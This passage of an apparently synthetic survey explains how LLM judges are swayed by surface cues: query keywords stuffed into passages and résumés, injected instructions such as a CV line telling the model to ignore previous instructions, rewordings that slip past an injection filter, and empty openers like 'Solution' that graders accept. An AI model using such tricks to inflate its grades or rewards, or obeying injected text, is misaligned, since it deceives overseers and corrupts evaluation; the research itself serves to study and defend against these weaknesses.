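# Keyword manipulation and confirmation bias in language models that rank and grade text

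## How language models grade text, and what counts as a surface cue

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label, compare or rank text. Developers use LLM judges to decide which of two chatbots answers better, to produce preference data for training other models, and to check whether an AI agent has finished its task. Search researchers use them to label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query, a job that once needed human assessors. People use LLM judges mainly because they cost less than human graders, but also because there is so much text to grade. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues point out in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) that the records agents leave of their work are now too many and too long for people to grade by hand.

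Words that have nothing to do with quality can change a language model judge's verdict. A website owner manipulates keywords by pasting popular search terms into a page to try to raise its score. In confirmation bias, something in the prompt suggests that the work is bad, and the judge then treats the same evidence as proof that it is. Researchers study both by comparing verdicts on the same item with and without the suspect words.

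### Scores, choices and rankings

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of judging: pointwise, pairwise and listwise. In pointwise judging, the model receives a single item and returns a score or a label. The scale for a chatbot's answer often runs from 1 to 10. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, use the usual 0 to 3 scale for search results, with 3 for a perfectly relevant passage, while *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a system that labels each document relevant or not relevant. In pairwise judging, the model receives two items and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it receives several candidates at once and puts them in order. Search systems often finish with a listwise step, in which a "reranker" reorders the candidates that a faster program has fetched.

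Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, argue that scores are more fragile than comparisons, because a judge with no reference answer has little to keep its score from shifting with the surrounding context. Comparing two answers reduces that problem, but the verdict can then depend on which answer appears first. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. For GPT-4o-mini, the answer shown first won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions. Both models picked winners even though, when they scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched pairs, so these figures describe hard cases, where an irrelevant detail is most likely to decide the result.

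Ye and colleagues write the judge's input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q is a question and R is the response to be judged. For a comparison, the input includes a second response. A short sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) casts the model as an expert evaluator, supplies the question and response, and requests step-by-step reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Many developers add more, such as a reference answer, a rubric that spells out the criteria, or a few example verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) covers rubrics and example verdicts.

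In practice, grading systems tend to collect further material that nobody planned as part of the test. Brown and colleagues mention a comment from an earlier human reviewer, a label from a cheaper first-pass screen, and a rubric that anticipates one particular failure. Their own judges also receive the full record of an agent's actions, along with tools for running code or querying a database. The model reads all of this in the same stream of text as the item, so any of it can affect the verdict.

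### The paired test

A surface cue is a feature of the text or its surroundings that can change the verdict but has no bearing on the quality being judged. Researchers can find one with a paired test, in which they hold the relevant content fixed, add or remove the cue, and compare the two verdicts. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, the judge returns y for the prompt P and ŷ for an altered prompt P̂, and a difference between y and ŷ suggests that the alteration changed the verdict. In one of their examples, two answers to a small vector calculation both reach the correct result, 11, but Assistant A sets it out more clearly. The experimenters then attach an invented book citation to Assistant B's answer. The mathematics has not changed, so a judge that switches from A to B has responded to the citation.

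Good alterations are harder to make than this suggests. Ye and colleagues require that the change preserve the answer's correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, while being large enough that it could have an effect. Whether a change has "no bearing" also depends on the criterion, so a word or label is a surface cue only relative to what the judge is supposed to measure. A cheerful tone is irrelevant to whether a sum is right, but it matters a great deal in a letter of condolence. A publication date is irrelevant to whether a proof is valid, but it helps a judge decide whether a list of train times is still useful.

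If the experimenter also knows the right verdicts, the paired test can measure damage as well as movement. Suppose a judge grades 100 items without the cue and gets 80 right. With the cue, 12 of those 80 turn wrong. The harmful flip rate, a measure that Brown and colleagues define, is 12 divided by 80, or 15%. The other 20 items stay out of the calculation because the judge had no correct verdict there to lose. They still matter for overall accuracy, since a cue can push a wrong verdict the right way by luck. If it corrects 6 of the 20, the full picture looks like this:

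| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the cue | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong without the cue | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Accuracy dropped by only six points, from 80% to 74%, although 18 verdicts changed. If the cue had corrected 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, and a report of accuracy alone would have shown no effect.

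### Separating the cue from chance

The cue may not have caused all 12 of those flips, because LLM judges change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In Yagubyan's repeated trials, an average of 13.6% of pairwise verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and one question reached 56%. That experiment used a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in the choice of each word. Verdicts still vary at a temperature of zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed four judges to one version each, set the temperature to zero and ran everything ten times. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for the least stable judge. They were far higher on close calls. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 40% on items where its verdict varied at all. The likely cause is the way cloud servers batch requests and round numbers,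 though Ayyagari did not isolate it.

Average scores can stay nearly the same while many individual outcomes change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then reran the identical set-up. The overall score moved by about one point, yet 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between win, loss and tie. These changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that moved between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Yorke therefore measures the effect of a new instruction as the excess over the disagreement between plain reruns. New criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, an excess of 6.7 percentage points.

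The results of Ye and colleagues show why it matters to compare a cue's effect with an unchanged rerun. Their robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added, and their consistency rate is the share that stay the same on an unchanged rerun. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when told which models had written the answers and 14.4% on an unchanged rerun, so the first figure may not reflect any bias towards famous names. It changed 36.2% when told that most people preferred one of the answers, which chance does not explain.

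Brown and colleagues reduce this noise by having the model judge each item three times without the cue and three times with it, and taking the majority verdict in each condition. Some noise remains, because a judge that reaches the right verdict on an item 70% of the time will return a correct majority of three only about 78% of the time. Noise also affects the harmful flip rate in a way that it doesn't affect an average score, because the rate starts from items the judge got right. Some of those verdicts were lucky and may turn wrong on a second attempt even without a cue. Calculating the same rate for an uncued rerun measures this effect. If 4 of the 80 correct verdicts in the example turn wrong on that rerun, then 5 of the 15 percentage points are background noise and roughly 10 are due to the cue.

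The number of repeats needed depends on the judge and on how close the decisions are. Ayyagari recommends at least five. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of eleven votes to recover the verdict of all 50 trials with 95% probability. Human ratings vary too. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 65% of users changed their ratings when they rated the same items again after a short interval. For both humans and models, only a systematic shift in one direction, not random variation, shows that a cue is affecting the ratings.

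### Where the cue sits

Some cues are in the text itself, such as repeated keywords, an emotional tone, extra length, bold headings or a fake reference. Others are attached to it, such as the name of the author, the source or the date. A third group is part of the task, as when the prompt states what the judge should expect to find or reports someone else's verdict. This division is useful because different people control each group. The writer controls the wording, the attached details usually come from a database or a website, and the developer controls the prompt, often without noticing that it contains a hint. A cue's position can also matter, even when its wording stays the same. Brown and colleagues found that their false reviewer's note had roughly half the effect when they moved it from the judge's standing instructions into the middle of the agent's record.

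Prompt injection, in which the judged text contains an instruction to the model, is a different problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack can work because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

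Phrases copied from a job advertisement into an otherwise unchanged CV are a surface cue. They may raise the score, but they contain no instructions, so a filter that searches for commands will not find them. A sentence in which a text praises itself, such as "this applicant meets every requirement", is closer to an instruction, but it counts here as a cue because it makes a claim without giving an order. Whether something is a cue does not depend on the writer's intent. Many cues are honest remarks that happen to be wrong, and Brown and colleagues treat their false note as a diagnostic probe rather than an attack.

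### Keyword stuffing in early web search

Keyword stuffing means adding the words of a query or criterion to a text so that it scores higher without answering better. The practice is much older than language models. Early search engines ranked pages largely by their content, often with some version of a formula called TF-IDF:

score(q, p) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)

The sum runs over every term t that appears in both the query q and the page p. TF, the term frequency, rises with the number of times the term appears on the page, and IDF gives more weight to terms that are rare across the whole collection. A page owner can exploit this by repeating a word, which raises TF without making the page more informative. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) classes such tricks as web spamming, meaning attempts to mislead a search engine into ranking a page higher than it deserves.

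Google still bans keyword stuffing. Its spam policy gives the example of a paragraph that repeats an offer of "unlimited app store credit" in slightly different words, and the policy now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results. But Google's John Mueller, in a reply that Search Engine Roundtable reported, called stuffing one of the first things people tried in the 1990s and said that search engines can usually ignore it easily. Language models don't add up word counts by formula, so they may or may not share the weakness of rankers that do. Tamber and Lin, among others, have tested this with passages stuffed with query words.

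### Confirmation bias and related terms

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research, uses the term for unwittingly seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. A lawyer who argues one side on purpose is therefore not an example. People show the bias even when testing ideas they have no reason to care about.

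The best-known demonstration of confirmation bias is Peter Wason's from 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tried only examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. If the actual rule was "any numbers in increasing order", every such test got a yes, and people kept the wrong guess. Testing 3-5-7 would have shown them it was wrong. In a later task, Wason showed people four cards, such as A, B, 4 and 7, and asked which they would turn over to test the claim that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 can refute the claim, but most people chose the A alone, or the A and the 4.

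Norman Wetherick objected in 1962 that we cannot tell from the triplets what a person was trying to do. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be trying to support "numbers increasing by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further data showing that some participants clearly understood how to test an idea by trying to refute it, but many did not. Wetherick's objection also applies to LLM judges, since we cannot tell from a flipped verdict alone how the judge arrived at it.

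Nickerson also describes a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross that is closer to grading. Two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her ability above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below. This is in effect a paired test on human judges, with the child's background as the cue. It tests only how people interpret evidence, because the viewers could not look for more. An LLM judge that only reads a text has the same limit, but a judge with tools can also be one-sided in what it looks for.

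Four other terms from this literature recur in the experiments on LLM judges, although researchers dispute how well psychological vocabulary fits a language model.

A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by describing the same material or task differently, for instance as a first draft instead of a final submission.

Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number or verdict on a later judgment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for it by asking a model to set a marketing budget. In one version only, the prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 87%.

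The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. In an example from Elangovan and colleagues, a fluent answer also seems more truthful.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour a position someone has stated over the truth, so it is hard to tell apart from confirmation bias when the hint in the prompt is another person's opinion.

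## Search results: query words inserted into irrelevant passages

To test whether keyword stuffing works on language models, researchers have them give a passage a relevance label from 0 to 3 for how well it answers a query. A 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 means it seems related but doesn't answer it. A 2 means it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material. A 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

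Search companies need such labels to measure the quality of their results. Researchers combine queries, passages and labels into test collections, which they use to score competing search systems. Many of these collections come from TREC, a yearly series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers also train ranking programs on relevance labels, so a systematic error in the labels can end up in the search engine.

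### Why models now write the labels

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, call labelling the most labour-intensive part of building a test collection. They add that human assessors' standards drift, because someone who comes across an unusually good passage may mark the next ones more harshly. A model can cheaply label each passage independently of the others. At mid-2024 prices, labelling 4,222 passages cost $2.63 with Llama 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4.

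*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing has used model labels alongside those of expert humans since late 2022, and that the organisers of one TREC competition used them in 2024. Bing's staff regularly check the model's labels against those of trained assessors. These checks are useful because a search system can be built specifically to do well with the automatic judge. One such system, described in work by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz that the paper cites, came 5th in the 2024 competition by the model's labels and 28th by human ones.

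### Nonsense with a query in it

Alaofi and colleagues illustrate keyword insertion in their own paper's subtitle, which includes the query "best café near me". Before their keyword experiments, they tested ordinary labelling. Nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, all from 2023 or 2024, labelled passages that NIST's assessors had already judged. They gave each model three prompts. The basic prompt gave the scale and asked for a number with no explanation. The rationale prompt asked for an explanation before the number. The utility prompt asked the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matched that, and how far to trust the page.

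In a review of the cases where the model and human disagreed, the most common error was a passage that contained the query's words but was no use to the person searching. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected.

That doesn't show that the words caused the mistakes, since a passage with more of the query's words may also be closer to the topic. So Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into passages that were otherwise irrelevant. For each of 53 queries, they made a nonsense passage from 100 words drawn at random from a standard sample of American English. They also took real passages that both NIST's assessors and the model had judged irrelevant, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted the query into both kinds of passage, either whole at a random point or as separate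 words at different points. The real passages make this a paired test, because the model had already judged the same text without the added words.

GPT-4 with the basic prompt gave a 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. It should have given a 3 to none of them. The 26% represents around 14 of 53 passages, a sample too small to put much weight on the exact percentage. Scattering the query's words through the passage caused this error less often than inserting the query whole. The other two prompts also reduced the error.

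With the basic prompt, GPT-4 raised a larger share of real irrelevant passages above 0 than it did of passages made of random words, but mostly to a 1. The real passages came from search results for the same query, so they made sense and were often on a neighbouring topic. Giving one of them a 1 is a much smaller error than giving random words a 3, since the scale defines a 1 as something that only seems related.

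The nine models differed a good deal. Most were susceptible to some degree, while GPT-4o largely resisted, especially when the passage was nonsense.

In a separate test, the passage opened with a sentence adapted from the definition of a score of 3, "The passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer". Alaofi and colleagues call this instruction injection, although the sentence only claims relevance and gives no instruction. It worked less well than inserting keywords. All the larger models except Command-R+ still gave every nonsense passage a 0.

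### What agreement with humans missed

To compare the models, Alaofi and colleagues use the mean absolute error, or MAE:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |mᵢ − rᵢ|

Here n is the number of passages, mᵢ is the model's label for passage i, and rᵢ is the label it should have given. For ordinary passages, rᵢ is the human assessor's label. For stuffed passages, rᵢ is always 0, so the MAE is the average label. If a judge labels 26 of 100 stuffed passages as 3 and the rest as 0, its MAE is 78/100, or 0.78. A judge that labels 78 of them as 1 and the rest as 0 has the same MAE, though it never labeled any passage a good answer. The MAE is useful for ranking models, but one has to look at the labels themselves to see what kind of mistake a model made.

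Until then, researchers had mostly checked LLM judges by measuring their overall agreement with people, and on that measure GPT-4 did well. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is the share of passages that the model and the human label the same way, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a passage relevant. Here a 2 or 3 counts as relevant and a 0 or 1 as irrelevant. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 agreed with NIST's assessors on 73% of passages. It labeled 53% relevant, while the assessors labeled 33% relevant. Chance agreement is therefore 0.53 × 0.33 + 0.47 × 0.67, or about 0.49, which makes κ roughly 0.47. Earlier studies had found similar agreement between human assessors.

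Most of GPT-4's errors were false positives. Out of every 100 passages, it called about 53 relevant, and the assessors agreed on only 30 of those. Of the 47 it rejected, the assessors judged only 4 relevant. It made nearly six false positives for every relevant passage it missed. Kappa doesn't show this imbalance, because disagreements in either direction lower it.

Agreement with humans also depends on which passages are in the collection. Ordinary search results don't include random words with a query in the middle, so they can't be used to test how a judge handles such passages. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and the average error on stuffed passages was −0.68. Judges that agreed more with humans tended to make smaller errors on these passages, but agreement accounted for less than half of the variation. The basic prompt in particular did badly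 on stuffed passages despite a good kappa.

### Passages that are already close to relevant

Tamber and Lin used the same basic prompt with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, on queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections. They inserted the query, or just its main words, at the start, middle or end of unrelated passages, up to three times. GPT-4o was almost never misled, giving a score of 3 to no more than 0.3% of the passages, averaged over all positions and repetitions.

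GPT-4o did much worse on the reverse test, which used passages that did answer the query and added one unrelated sentence, picked at random from a collection of web text. With the sentence at the start, GPT-4o gave 53.2% of the passages a 3, the full mark, and nearly all of them at least a 2. With the sentence at the end, the share of 3s was 30.6%. When a second sentence was added at the start, the share of 3s rose slightly, to 55.7%, although the extra irrelevant text should have lowered the scores.

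The results for GPT-4o, with the addition always at the start, are easier to compare side by side:

| Passage before the change | Text added | Given a 3 | Given a 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the query | The query, once | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Previously given a 2 | The query, once | 46.0% | 93.7% |
| The judge's top-scoring passage | One unrelated sentence | 53.2% | 97.9% |
| A 200-word answer written by GPT-4o | One unrelated sentence | 100% | 100% |

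The second row helps to explain why one study found a serious weakness to keywords and the other found almost none. Inserting query words did not raise the labels of passages unrelated to the query, but it raised passages that already had part of an answer to full marks in nearly half of cases. It lowered the label in about 6% of cases, which nobody has explained. Alaofi and colleagues' irrelevant passages fall somewhere between these two kinds because a search system had retrieved them for the query, whereas Tamber and Lin drew theirs at random from 8.4 million passages.

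The comparison also depends on the model and the threshold for success. The 26% figure is for GPT-4, and GPT-4o resisted nonsense in both studies. Tamber and Lin count an attack as successful only if the passage gets at least a 2, which would exclude most of the earlier study's errors on real irrelevant passages, since those were 1s.

The form of the query seems to matter too. Most TREC queries are questions or short phrases, while those in SciFact, a science collection, are claims written by experts. Llama 3.1 gave a score of 2 or higher to 25.3% of unrelated passages that opened with such a claim, compared with 0.5% for the 2019 TREC queries. Tamber and Lin suggest that the claim format may be the reason, which is plausible because a claim pasted into a passage looks like a statement on the subject, whereas pasting in a question doesn't supply an answer.

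The 53% is harder to interpret than the keyword results, because the judge had already given these passages its top score and the unrelated sentence only failed to lower it. The passages still contained the answer. On a strict reading of the scale, a passage with a stray sentence is no longer "dedicated to the query" and should get a 2, but giving a useful passage a 3 instead is off by only one step. The mistake is more worrying when someone adds the sentence on purpose, because an advertiser or propagandist could attach a message to a good answer and keep its place at the top of the results. In another test, Tamber and Lin added sentences from a collection of toxic text, and GPT-4o still gave a 3 to 41.4% of the passages, compared with 63.1% when the added sentences were harmless and of similar length.

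A more careful prompt partly helped. It told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to any passage with completely unrelated content, and to give a 0 if irrelevant content was harmful. On the 2019 queries, across all positions and numbers of inserted sentences, the share of full marks fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. But about 90% of the passages still got at least a 2, and the judge's MAE against human labels on normal passages rose from 0.563 to 0.637.

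### Separating the words from the meaning

Inserting a query into a passage adds both the query's words and its subject. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the two by testing three sentences, each placed at the start of passages that both humans and the model had found irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence said that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives, which answers the question without using its words. The second said that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping, which doesn't answer the question. The third was the query itself.

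Yu and colleagues tested this on four small open models. With the first sentence, most of the models gave a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning when the query words are missing, but the scale assigns a 2 to an answer hidden among other material, which describes these passages well, so only the 1s are clearly too low. With the second sentence, Gemma 3 4B gave labels about as high as it had given to the real answer, while Qwen3 8B mostly gave 0s. With the bare query, Gemma labelled most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, while Qwen and Mistral 7B mostly did not.

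With Gemma, adding a sentence that mentioned the query words helped a passage as much as adding one that answered the question, and adding the query alone helped more than either. In both this study and that of Alaofi and colleagues, inserting the whole query was more effective than inserting its words. This may be because a query at the top of a passage looks like a heading, but neither study tested that.

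Besides making these errors, the models were generally lenient. On the 0 to 3 scale, the four models Yu and colleagues tested "overrated" between 45% and 67% of ordinary passages, meaning they gave a higher label than humans did, and underrated only 5% to 12%. Most of the errors were modest, with irrelevant passages often getting a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

On the 2019 queries, Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly called a passage relevant as when it did so correctly. The average probability it gave to its own label was 97.6% in the wrong cases and 97.7% in the correct ones. Asking models to compare two passages instead of labeling them gave mixed results. For 24% to 45% of pairs, a model's choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the passages. When the choice stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

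A lenient judge already gives a 1 to many irrelevant passages, so some stuffed passages will get a 1 whatever words they contain. It therefore helps to start from passages that the model had rejected, as both studies did.

### Is word overlap a fair clue?

A judge has good reason to consider the query's words. On the web as a whole, a page that mentions goldfish and growth is far more likely to answer the goldfish question than a page that mentions neither, and search engines relied on this for decades. Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier research in which matching words also influenced human assessors, and they don't claim that the weakness is unique to language models.

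Matching words are a much less useful clue to relevance among the passages that a judge actually sees. A search system chose those passages partly because they contain the query's words, so the irrelevant ones contain them too. A rough calculation from Alaofi and colleagues' word counts and GPT-4's error rates suggests that the passages human assessors called relevant and those they called irrelevant both contained about 73% of the query's words on average. The share of matching words was therefore almost useless for telling the two groups apart, yet GPT-4's false positives were concentrated among the passages with the most matches.

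None of these researchers gave the stuffed passages to human assessors, so their work doesn't show how people would compare with the models. A trained assessor seems very unlikely to call a hundred random words a perfect answer, but a tired one might well give a grade of 1 to a passage on a neighbouring topic that happens to repeat the query.

Another way to find out what a judge relies on is to have it highlight the relevant text. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a test on Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. The models had to do the same, so it was possible to count how often a correct label came with the right evidence. The paper concludes that models can save much of the human work in building a collection but cannot replace the assessors.

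### Filters and other languages

One possible remedy for keyword stuffing is to remove the stuffed words before the judge sees the passage. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on two newer open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They inserted either the query or an instruction to the judge into passages from TREC's 2022 collection, in English and seven other languages. They then ran the passages through PromptArmor, a filter that has a language model find and delete injected text.

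The table gives the rate of false positives, measured against human labels, for insertions in English:

| | No insertion | Query | Query, filtered | Instruction | Instruction, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 21% | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 29% | 54% | 30% |

(In their text, Vo and colleagues give lower rates for passages with no insertion, 19% and 23%, and don't explain why. Subtracting those from the figures for stuffed passages would make the effect of the query look about three points larger.)

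Keywords did less damage than instructions in English, but they worked in every language tested. With the query in Arabic, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai or Vietnamese, GPT-OSS had false positive rates of 25% to 31%, all above the 22% for untouched passages. Instructions were much less dependable, with GPT-OSS rates of 69% in English, 38% in Russian and 18% in Swahili, which is lower than with no insertion. A list of forbidden English words would therefore miss a lot of keyword stuffing, and such a list would be hard to maintain for every language.

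Vo and colleagues write that the filter removes instructions well in any language but usually leaves query words in place, because the filtering model doesn't classify them as an attack. That makes sense, since nearly every good search result contains some of the query's words. Their numbers show the difference less clearly, because although the filter lowered the rate far more for instructions, the rates after filtering are almost the same for both. They also built a version of the filter that targets inserted queries and removes nearly all exact copies, and it isn't clear which version produced the filtered rates.

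Even the improved filter is easy to get around. Some reworded versions of the query got through, which suggests that it was looking for exact matches. The hardest insertions to stop were natural-looking text that did not answer the query. With these in English, Qwen3's false positive rate after filtering was 35%. When a passage contained no clear injection, the filter also sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text, so the judge had to label a damaged passage.

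### Job keywords in a résumé

Judging a job application is much like judging a search result. The advertisement serves as the query and the résumé as the passage, and the judge decides how well the résumé fits the advertisement. An applicant can copy the advertisement's vocabulary without having done any of the work it describes.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested this on 13 models that were free to the public in mid-2025. Each model acted as an experienced recruiter and rated applicants for a finance director post from 1 to 100. Two of the applicants did not deserve an interview. One had a well-written résumé from a career in the service industry and no background in finance. The other had a service-industry résumé full of financial terms in absurd places, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital.

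GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both résumés a 10, and GPT-4o's response described the stuffed one as resembling satire or an incoherent imitation of finance experience. Nine other models rated the stuffed résumé 5 to 20 points higher than the plain one. The increase was much larger for the last two models, from 15 to 92 for Grok 3 and from 10 to 89.5 for Mistral's Magistral.

Those two jumps are hard to attribute to chance, but the test was small. The models rated only two résumés, three times each, and these were separate documents rather than one text with and without keywords. Grok 3 was also a poor judge of résumés in general. In another part of the study, it gave 92 to both a human resources manager and a bank team manager with a graphic design degree when they applied for the same human resources job. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger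 test, in which hidden job keywords improved an applicant's rating in roughly 9% to 23% of cases with small open models. Invented work experience and false instructions were more effective.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the qualifications and most of the job-related phrases fixed and changed the rest of the résumé. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some better qualified than others, and wrote each résumé in five ways: as plain bullet points, with extra padding, as paragraphs, in polished AI prose, and with the kind of errors software introduces when it extracts text from a file. A program checked that each version kept the facts. Six small open models then scored every résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates.

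Changing the presentation altered the verdict in 28% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model, with each model in its main set-up. Some pairs of candidates were equally qualified, so a small change in scores was enough to alter the result. Still, the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, put the stronger candidate first 78% of the time and changed its verdict in 30% of comparisons.

The study also included two older programs that only match words. They changed just 4% and 5% of their verdicts, as expected, because the rewritten résumés kept the same key phrases. But they put the stronger candidate first only about half the time, so going back to word matching would make verdicts more consistent but leave them inaccurate.

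Applicants who stuff their résumés may also gain less than these tests suggest, because each test changes one résumé and leaves the others unchanged. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that applicants who added text to influence the model each gained less as more applicants in the same pool did so. When most or all of the résumés contained such text, it no longer gave anyone a consistent advantage.

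## Marking answers: openers, persuasion and expressions of doubt

Marking an answer right or wrong looks easier than labelling a search result, because the judge is often given the correct answer. A typical prompt contains the question, a reference answer and the response, and asks for a YES or a NO. Developers use these marks to test and train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a question several times, a judge marks each attempt, and training makes the attempts marked YES more likely. If the judge makes a systematic mistake, the model learns to exploit it.

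### Judges that rarely say "wrong"

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for how judges treat ordinary right and wrong work, with no cue added. The study, done at the National University of Singapore, used 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 generation, each wrote feedback for the students, then judged every model's feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models.

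Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. If 925 of 1,000 items are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones gets 888 valid and 19 invalid items right. Its accuracy is about 91%, slightly below the 92.5% it would score by calling everything valid.

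A developer who knows both rates can correct for the leniency. If g is the true share of valid feedback, v⁺ the share of valid items the judge accepts and v⁻ the share of invalid items it rejects, then the share it accepts overall is:

P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

In the example P is 94.4%, and solving for g recovers 92.5%. The correction is sensitive to small errors, though. With rates like these, an error of one percentage point in P changes the estimate of g by almost five points. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all the judges at once. When they calibrated it on human labels for five models, their largest error in estimating the share for a held-out model averaged 1.2 percentage points, whereas the worst single judge had been off by 17.6.

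This corrects the average but doesn't change the individual marks. To improve those, Jain and colleagues tried rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 judges rejected, but this still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

Newer judges also lean towards accepting answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports judges' accuracy on part of a benchmark and a "leniency" figure, which appears to be the share of a judge's errors that were wrong acceptances. With a basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 had 96.2% accuracy and 74% leniency, GPT-5.5 had 96.8% and 82%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had 93.7% and 97%. A longer prompt reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's leniency from 71% to 28%, but its accuracy also fell, from 97.4% to 93.5%, because it began to reject good answers. The longer prompt hardly changed Gemini's leniency.

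There are exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges used in training, cites a test in which the mathematics judge AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Brown and colleagues studied judges that grade AI agents and found that a false note alleging failure usually did more damage than one alleging success.

Leniency can make a judge vulnerable to confirmatory phrasing, meaning words that suggest the answer is right. A lenient judge in effect passes any answer without a visible fault, while a strict one passes only answers that are visibly right. The two differ most on text that gives no evidence either way. An empty response contains no mistakes, and a sentence saying that an expert has checked the work adds a reason to accept it but none to reject it. The Singapore study used no such cues, so this explanation needs support from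 experiments that did.

### Empty answers that pass

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave model judges ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers, which models often use to begin their reasoning: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", plus the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers gave the judges the reference answer and prompted the general-purpose models to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

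Every YES was therefore a false positive. The table gives the average rate over the ten empty responses. The first two question sets cover many subjects, and the other three contain mathematics problems, from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition level (AIME).

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
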